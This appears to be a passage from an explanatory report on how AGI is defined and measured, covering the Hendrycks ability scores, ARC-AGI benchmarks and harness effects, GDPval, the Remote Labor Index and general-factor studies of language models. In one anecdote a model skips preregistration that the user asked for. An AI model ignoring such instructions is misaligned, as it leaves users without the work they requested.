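| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
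| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what was discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
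| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that separate the two models come from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Both models scored zero for memory storage because a model's training ends before people start to use it and, by this account, it learns nothing lasting from them.

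In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore a measurement of a model from August 2025 and does not show the state of AI in late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and let anyone grade a newer model. But they accept that different graders could reach different totals, so the test is less objective than a percentage makes it seem.

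### What a score of 90 can hide

The total is a simple sum. If $x_i$ is the share of the marks that a system earns in ability $i$, its score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} 10\,x_i$$

Suppose a system earns full marks in nine of the ten abilities and none in long-term memory storage, for a total of $9 \times 10 + 0 = 90$. A second system that earns nine-tenths of the marks in every ability also scores 90. The second would be slightly weak in every ability, while the first would excel at most tasks but be unable to remember new information from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use the first case to warn that the total could mislead, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

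*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because strengths can hide a missing ability, and proposes a score that depends on how balanced the abilities are. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten shares together and takes the tenth root, illustrates the effect. The forgetful system would then score 0 instead of 90. But if it earned one point out of 10 for memory, it would score 79, so this formula exaggerates tiny improvements in the weakest abilities.

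The choice of formula affects how close a machine seems to AGI but not whether it qualifies, because both formulas give 100 only for full marks in every ability. If people accept a lower score, the choice can also affect whether a machine qualifies. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, forecast when a model would score above 95. To score that high, a system must earn at least half the points in every ability, which rules out complete amnesia but allows quite a bad memory.

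### Whether human tests work on machines

Researchers identified the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities by studying how people differ. This method works well for distinguishing one person from another, but it can't detect an ability that every test-taker has to the same degree. A machine might lack such an ability, and nobody would have written a test for it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by adding tasks aimed at known weaknesses of AI, such as a question about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never took place. These tasks don't cover weaknesses that are still unknown.

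A task can also measure one thing in people and another in machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, is a standard measure of reasoning. According to Khoja and Hiscott, most people beat the top models when both see the pictures, but the models score 15 to 40 points higher with a description in words than with pictures, which puts them ahead of most people. So the picture version seems to test largely how well a machine interprets images. Khoja and Hiscott take this as favorable evidence about the models' reasoning, and it may be, but it also supports Mitchell's warning that a score may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person.

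In the original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues defended their approach by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised the answers, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These are sensible precautions against cheating, but neither would fix a task that measures the wrong ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with a well-tested theory and a precise comparison with educated adults, but points out that the theory's long record does not guarantee that the tasks and weights chosen for AI are right.

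Requiring a perfect score for general intelligence is also too strict. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, earned a university degree and wrote a dozen books. An examiner who applied the points as written would deduct all 20 for visual and auditory processing and another 8 for the working-memory tasks that involve images or sounds, leaving her with at most 72. Nobody would conclude from that score that she lacked general intelligence. A sensible examiner would adapt the tasks for her, but it is unclear how far they should be adapted for a machine.

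Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness. For example, a model might keep an enormous transcript in its working memory because it can't form long-term memories, or look up facts with a search tool because its own recall is unreliable.

Critics have asked how far this rule extends. GPT-5 took the test in a mode that sometimes lets it write out its reasoning before it answers, and one could say that it uses writing to cover up a weakness in logic. People do the same when they work out a sum on paper. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the transcript method is inefficient and expensive, but that doesn't show that a model using it lacks the ability.

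Khoja and Hiscott, writing before most of this criticism appeared, gave a better reason. They said that a long transcript isn't practical over weeks or months and that the model resets with every new session. If the problem is that the transcript doesn't work, the test could follow a clear rule, which is to ask the system in March about something it learned in January and accept any method that produces the right answer. But that rule would also give credit to a workaround that succeeded, which Hendrycks and colleagues seem to rule out when they say in the original paper that looking things up is no substitute for integrated memory. They would have to choose between testing what a system can do and testing how it does it.

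### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, rates systems separately on performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do), rather than setting a single threshold for AGI. On the performance scale, "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

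The scheme separates questions that people often treat as one, but it was loose enough that readers disagree about how it classified the chatbots of the time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the researchers considered them "Competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level. Others report that ChatGPT counted as "Emerging" AGI, the lowest general level.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, also lists ten abilities, but not the same ten. For example,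 it gives speed a tenth of the marks, while Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

Their procedure has three steps. The examiners give a system a wide range of secret tasks, checked by an independent party. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty. The second step is the main improvement, since Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

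They also treat tools differently, testing the whole system with any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and these may be impossible to separate. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, the software around it that supplies memory, tools and prompts, just as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. At a minimum, they would give the human participants the same tools. This is fairer than banning workarounds, but it can change what a task measures, as when internet access turns a history quiz into a test of searching.

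The framework has produced no results so far. The paper profiles three imaginary systems but no real ones, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in their coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The paper doesn't set a threshold for AGI. The closest it comes is to say that a system scoring above the human median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world situations.

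A typical person doesn't meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the chance of being above the median in all of them would be $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true proportion would be higher, but still well under half. Most adults would therefore have significant cognitive weaknesses under Burnell and colleagues' rule, which applies that description to any system below the median in even one faculty.

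### Which humans

The reference group affects all these verdicts, but to different degrees. In the Turing test, "human" refers to both the witness who competes with the machine and the judge. GPT-4.5 passed against ordinary participants in a five-minute chat. It might do worse against people who study language models for a living. However, Hager and colleagues report that participants who said they knew more about such models, or used chatbots more often, weren't consistently better at spotting them.

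*A Definition of AGI* compares GPT-5 with a well-educated adult and concludes that it wasn't AGI. That conclusion holds for almost any group of adults. Using an average adult as the standard would make the questions about calculus and the Congress of Vienna easier, but this would help GPT-5 little because it already had nearly full marks for mathematics and general knowledge. It lost most of its points on things that hardly anyone needs an education to do, such as remembering yesterday's conversation.

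A higher standard would have produced a lower score. "Well-educated" is already ambitious, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks represent someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not merely someone with a degree. But such a person still isn't a specialist in everything. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares AI with human experts and finds it weaker at some especially important skills, such as doing original research or running a company. A machine could get full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' test and still fall short of those experts.

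Google DeepMind has changed the group of people it compares AI systems with. Its 2023 levels used adults who had the relevant skill, while its 2026 framework uses a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. Almost nobody in a representative sample can translate from Portuguese into Korean, so even a clumsy program would rank above the 99th percentile, though it might come last among professional translators. The choice of group would hardly matter for a task like recognising a face, because the two groups would contain nearly the same people.

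The right group of people to compare a machine with depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants to replace a translator needs to compare the machine with translators. Someone who wants to know whether a machine has the general abilities that people share should compare it with ordinary adults, and will learn more from tasks that nearly all adults can do.

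## Tests of learning new tasks and of doing paid work

François Chollet, a computer scientist and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, builds tests from puzzles that most people can solve without training. He chose such puzzles because of his theory of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that measuring skill is a mistake, because a developer can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data or built-in knowledge.

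### Skill that a developer can buy

One of his examples is a kind of lookup table. Suppose an engineer records a vast number of situations from a video game and stores a good move beside each one. A simple program then finds the stored situation closest to the current one and plays its move. With enough recordings, it could beat anyone at that game, but it would be useless at a different one. The engineer could also write the knowledge in by hand. Either way, the program scores higher without getting better at handling anything new.

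Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or roughly how little experience a system needs to become good at a task that is new to it. In simplified form, each task contributes

$$\text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test differs from the practice. The full formula averages these contributions over many tasks and gives more weight to the tasks we value more.

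Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.1 of experience, its fraction is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If the second needs 0.9, its fraction is 0.5/1.0, or 0.5. The first system is five times as intelligent on this task, although a test of skill would show no difference.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter did with their environments. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for every possible agent, but Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence has to start from a chosen range of tasks, and that for now the only sensible choice is the tasks people do. He also describes general intelligence as a matter of degree, so nobody can say whether a system is AGI without first picking a range of tasks and a threshold.

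*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The doubt seems justified. A machine built with the ability to do every human job would score badly on Chollet's formula, because no task would require it to adapt, yet most people would call it intelligent. Chollet says he is offering a definition that is useful for research, not the one true definition.

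### From coloured grids to unexplained games

Chollet's paper introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, made up of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few before-and-after pairs, works out the rule without any explanation, and draws the "after" grid for a new case. In one puzzle, the rule is that a diagonal line extends across the grid until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, how to count to about ten, and what symmetry is.

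The test stayed difficult for several years. The winners of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did so well that Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. They take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals.

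Chollet had tried to choose puzzles that nobody could mass-produce for practice, but his ARC Prize Foundation now believes that this failed. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation suspects that this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's correct colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much the data helped its score.

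The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover them by trial and error. In one game, tu93, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols and has to find out what moves, what is dangerous and what finishes the level. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Only 25 of the games are public, and the foundation deliberately made the private ones different from them.

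The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system finishes it in $a$ actions, it earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, with level 2 worth twice as much as level 1, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and a system finishes the first in 10 actions, the next two in 20 each, and never finishes the last two. It earns 1, ¼, ¼, 0 and 0, so its score for the game is

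$$\frac{1(1) + 2(\tfrac14) + 3(\tfrac14)}{1+2+3+4+5} = 15\%$$

even though it completed three of the five levels. The squaring makes trial and error expensive, since a system that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets only 1% for the level.

The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept those that at least two of them could finish. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can finish every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because two finishers out of ten were enough for a game to qualify.

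### The record from March to September 2026

The best scores rose from near zero to near the maximum in about six months. All scores in this table are for the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
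| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | ARC Prize's | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Adapted to OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original results, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. Those results used the second-best of ten players as the human baseline. The revised paper uses roughly the median of the players who finished each level, and Opus comes first. The main finding barely changed, since every model still scored below 1%, but the new order shows that a ranking can depend on the scoring rule.

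ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes everyone who gave up on a level, so the typical person tested would have been easier to beat. The foundation admits that it had expected this measure, action efficiency, to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

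### What the harness contributes

Astra's two September scores differ by 37 points, although the model and the games were the same, because the two harnesses preserve different information. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and uses compaction, which summarises the history when it grows too long.

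The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, but 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort.

OpenAI had reported the problem in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and, in longer games, its oldest moves, so the model had to work out each game again on every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that score with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5's score is for the semi-private games, which are harder, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's model was better.

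Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He ruled out harnesses built specifically for the games, and a test with researchers at Duke University shows why. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness, which its designers had developed on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. The 97.1% score therefore reflects the designers' ingenuity more than the model's ability to learn.

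Both of Astra's scores depend on the harness as well as the model, as Bennett's argument about software and hardware would predict. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because people at the testing centre can remember what they were thinking one move earlier. But if the threshold for AGI were, say, 85% on this benchmark, Astra would pass with one harness and fail with the other, so a rule of this kind has to specify the harness as well as the score.

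### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The foundation still declined to call the model AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow range of skills. Unlike much of life, its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing changes until the player moves.

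Chollet's own formula gives another reason for caution. An action count measures how much experience a system needs inside the game, but not what it knew beforehand. Chollet recommended in 2019 that testers compare only systems with similar priors, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has very different priors from a visitor to a testing centre. The games avoid words and cultural symbols to reduce the model's advantage, but this can't remove it entirely. Astra may have learned the games more efficiently than people did, or it may have started with more useful knowledge.

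The score also doesn't account for thinking time or money. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize estimates that a human participant cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. That gap matters less for a definition of AGI than for a business, because the price of computing may fall.

Chollet's puzzles also raise a question of construct validity. He wrote in 2019 that nobody had established whether success on them predicted success at anything else. The foundation now argues that its first two benchmarks signalled the arrival of reasoning models and useful coding agents. This is some evidence of validity, but the foundation made the connection afterwards. A stronger test would be to predict from ARC-AGI-3 scores which models will be best at learning an unfamiliar job, and then check the predictions.

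### Chollet's stopping rule

The foundation replaces each benchmark when models become too good at it, so critics could accuse it of changing the standard. Its defence is that the rule behind the benchmarks has stayed the same. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on an earlier competition, states that every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". According to Chollet, this process will end with AGI, which will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

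Under this rule, a single suitable task is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived, and the foundation produced 135 of them in March 2026. Showing that AGI has arrived is harder, because a failure to find such a task might only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. Cryptographers have the same difficulty. They can prove a cipher weak by breaking it, but they usually trust one because many capable people have tried to break it for years and failed.

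A limited search would make the rule testable in practice. For example, a panel of designers might have a year and a fixed budget to find ten easy tasks that a given machine fails. A task might count as easy if eight out of ten untrained adults can do it within 20 minutes. These numbers are arbitrary, but people who disagreed about AGI could accept them in advance. The definition of "easy" would matter a great deal. The foundation's own standard, two finishers out of ten, is a loose one. The panel would also have to decide whether physical tasks count. If they do, machines might keep failing tasks such as folding a stranger's laundry for a long time.

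Even then, the rule might be too strict. A machine could run a hospital and still fail at a visual puzzle that children can solve. Under Chollet's rule, it would not be AGI as long as designers could keep finding such puzzles, even if the puzzles mattered little.

It isn't yet clear whether Astra counts as AGI under Chollet's rule. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, and Astra's score of 62.7% falls short of that. But much of the shortfall comes from Astra losing its reasoning between moves, a handicap the human players didn't have. For its next benchmarks, the foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Ordinary people don't find it easy to improve an AI system, so tests of self-improvement would measure something other than the gap that Chollet's rule describes.

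### OpenAI's economic criterion

An employer has little reason to care how a machine acquired its skills. Under OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems" count as AGI once they do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. This definition doesn't mention learning, so a machine that could already do every job would qualify even if it scored poorly on Chollet's formula.

"Most" and "humans" can each mean several things, and the other terms need definitions too. "Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much supervision is allowed, so it is unclear whether a system would qualify if a manager had to check its work every hour. "Outperform" could mean doing better work or doing acceptable work more cheaply. A program that drafts slightly worse contracts than a lawyer for a hundredth of the price would outperform the lawyer only in the second sense.

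The meaning of "economically valuable work" also changes as machines improve. In 1800 most American workers farmed. Machines now do most of the heavy labour on farms, and farming accounts for about 1% of the American economy. A machine that could do most of the valuable work of 1800 would be far from doing most of today's. The same could happen with AI, because work that machines do cheaply tends to fall in price, while people move to work that machines can't do. Any list of economically valuable work would therefore need a date.

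### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI came fairly close to writing such a list with GDPval, a test it published in 2025. Its researchers chose 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. They included only jobs that people do mostly on a computer. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a care plan. Other professionals in the same field compare the machine's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the machine wins or ties.

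In the first GDPval results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 83% for its GPT-5.4. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, and that this leaves open whether the model meets the charter's standard. The missing result weakens the claim that AGI has arrived, because GDPval is much closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI than a set of puzzle games is.

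A high GDPval score wouldn't settle whether a system has general intelligence either. The test leaves out mainly physical occupations, such as plumbing and building, which make up a large part of the economy. It also leaves out much of what office workers do, because each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files. A real accountant may first have to find out what the client wants and get missing receipts from a colleague. The score also counts every loss equally, so slightly plain slides count as much as legal advice that would have lost the case.

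The Remote Labor Index, which researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole projects. The researchers collected 240 jobs that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, product animations and video games. The average project had taken a person almost 30 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but models have improved a great deal since then.

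A client paid for each project in the index, so its designers needed no theory about which tasks are valuable. But the index only covers work that a client can hand to a stranger online, and it excludes projects that require working in a team or talking to the client along the way. Freelancers do a lot of both. A freelance designer, for example, often shows the client a rough version and starts again if the client hates it. The index also leaves out what long-serving employees know about their own organisation, which is often why a company employs them instead of hiring freelancers.

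Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, proposed a test in January 2026 that would include some of these missing parts. In his "Turing-AGI Test", the candidate, either a machine or a skilled person, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and a video-calling program. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate, who might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the job as well as the skilled person. Since the judge invents the work, developers can't prepare for a fixed set of questions.

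This design combines Chollet's focus on learning with the charter's focus on useful work. It also handles the harness problem fairly well, because the machine and the person use the same computer. But Ng proposed the test without reporting any results, and some details would need settling before anyone could run it. One judge might choose a call centre and another a tax office, and a machine could pass the first test but fail the second. To support a claim about "most" work, judges would have to draw many jobs from a list that represented the whole economy.

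A few days is also a short time in most jobs. A new call-centre operator can become competent in that time, but it takes a probation period of several months for her employer to find out whether she will remember in June what a customer told her in January, or whether her manager can leave her in charge for a week. A machine could go through the same probation, but the test would be slow and expensive, and its developer might well release a newer model before it was over.

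## Whether the tests agree with one another

Two tests of AGI can agree on how machines rank, on which machines count as AGI, or on both. For language models, the tests largely agree on the ranking but agree very little on which models count as AGI.

### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He thought a single underlying quantity, general intelligence, was responsible. Psychologists still argue about that explanation, but they have found the same pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests. They call it a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across tests.

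To find it, researchers can combine all the scores into one weighted total, choosing the weights so that the total captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. Suppose there are $K$ tests, scored on a common scale, and every pair has the same correlation $r$, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The total then captures this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

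With five tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 3/5, or 60%. With five unrelated tests it is still 20%, because the total can always be made identical to one of them. Shares from small sets of tests therefore overstate how much the tests agree.

### The factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor among AI systems. In the 2024 version, they tested 591 models from a public repository on 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In people, it usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

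Some of the difference has mundane causes. A model doesn't get tired, so it can answer thousands of questions. Longer tests measure more precisely, so they tend to correlate more strongly. For the shorter half of the tests, the average correlation was 0.63. All twelve tests also used text, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore declined to call what they had found AGI. They left open whether the models had intelligence or mainly achievement, psychologists' term for acquired knowledge and skill.

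*Defining Intelligence*, by Gignac and Szodorai, had already proposed that "AGI" should refer to this shared variance, whatever the level of ability. That would make AGI fairly easy to test for, but the term would no longer imply a high level of ability. Researchers have found general factors in dogs and deer too, and a collection of very weak chatbots would have one if the ones better at arithmetic were also better at history.

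Later studies used newer models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. This agreement is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number so that people can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension captures about half the variance in the data behind the index. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so the analysis estimates the missing scores from those of similar models.

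Differences in release date complicate all these figures. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 at almost everything, so tests given to models from several different years will correlate even if they measure unrelated abilities. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to correct for this. Among the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, one dimension accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark by release date and replaced each score with its distance above or below the line, so a model that scored 70 when the line predicted 60 would get +10. After this correction, one dimension still accounted for 77% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. Models that were unusually good for their release date on one benchmark therefore tended to be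 unusually good on the others.

Krakauer also reports that the share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among models released in the following six months. He infers that developers had begun to specialise and that AI is not heading towards AGI. But each figure comes from seven models, so a couple of unusual releases could have caused the fall.

He also reports that after subtracting the general factor, most pairs of benchmarks are negatively correlated, by −0.24 on average, which he interprets as a trade-off between abilities. But the subtraction alone would produce nearly the same result. Because his benchmarks have almost equal weights, the five remainders for each model must add up to roughly zero. If their variances are similar, their average correlation will be about −0.25, whatever the benchmarks measure. The average is therefore not evidence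 of a trade-off, though it may be meaningful which benchmarks remain positively correlated.

Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts mainly to changes in the models studied and to benchmark sets that cover too little.

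### What could produce the factor

A general factor shows that scores rise together but not why. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability affects performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Similarly, pupils at a rich school may be better at both swimming and the violin than pupils at a poor one because the school can afford a pool and a music teacher. The test scores would look much the same in either world.

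The contingent explanation is plausible because most of these models have the same basic design and learned from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers try to score well on the same benchmarks. Larger models also tend to do better across tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor. A company with more money can train a bigger model on more data and give it more practice on each kind of task, which would raise all the model's scores without any single ability behind them. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) similarly argue that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out other explanations.

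Epoch AI did find a little evidence for the contingent world. The second-largest dimension, after the general one, separated models that were good at practical computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the practical end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the dimension "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the dimension was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI puts little weight on it.

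A better test would be to write a benchmark for something unusual and see whether models' scores on it correlate with their scores on the other benchmarks. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it.

### Jaggedness

Jaggedness means being far above people at some tasks and below them at others. It may seem incompatible with a general factor, but the factor comes from comparing models with one another, while jaggedness comes from comparing them with people. The models in this invented example have a perfect general factor and are still very jagged:

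| | Science quiz | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Ordinary adult | 50 | 85 |

A single number is enough to describe each model, since Model C is best at both tests and Model A is worst at both. But no position on that scale fits the adult, who scores below Model A on the quiz and far above Model C on the puzzles. We therefore can't use a rising index of general capability to predict when machines will reach "human level". The intervals on such an index are also partly a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that they are determined by modelling assumptions, as they are for IQ.

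In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, or what he called "Jagged AGI". He took AGI to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer. He asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and it worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games on its first attempt.

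It also wrote a research paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. On a first reading, he thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The model also didn't preregister its methods, which means committing to them publicly in advance, although he had asked it to.

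These were informal trials with one person's prompts, and no human experts did the same tasks. But they suggest that tests disagree partly because a single piece of work can have both strengths and weaknesses. The paper would probably score highly on a test with separate marks for the question, the data and the analysis, but it would fail a test of whether a journal would publish it as it stood.

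Tests can also rank models in the same order but differ on which ones qualify as AGI. In the invented example, with a threshold of 55, all three models would qualify on the science quiz and none would on the visual puzzles.

### Earlier tests applied to Astra

The AGI Society runs the field's conference and journal. In September 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the society tried to check claims that AGI had arrived against tests that researchers had already proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", so it compares Astra with many candidate tests, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, ARC-AGI and Nilsson's employment test, which measures the fraction of human jobs that a machine can do acceptably. Some of the benchmarks it considers involve robots, driving or scientific discovery.

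For many of these tests, nobody knows whether Astra passes. The evidence on the imitation game and the Lovelace test comes from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it creates something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. Other abilities on the list had no direct result for Astra. A missing result isn't a failure, but without these results nobody can yet count how many of the proposed tests Astra passes.

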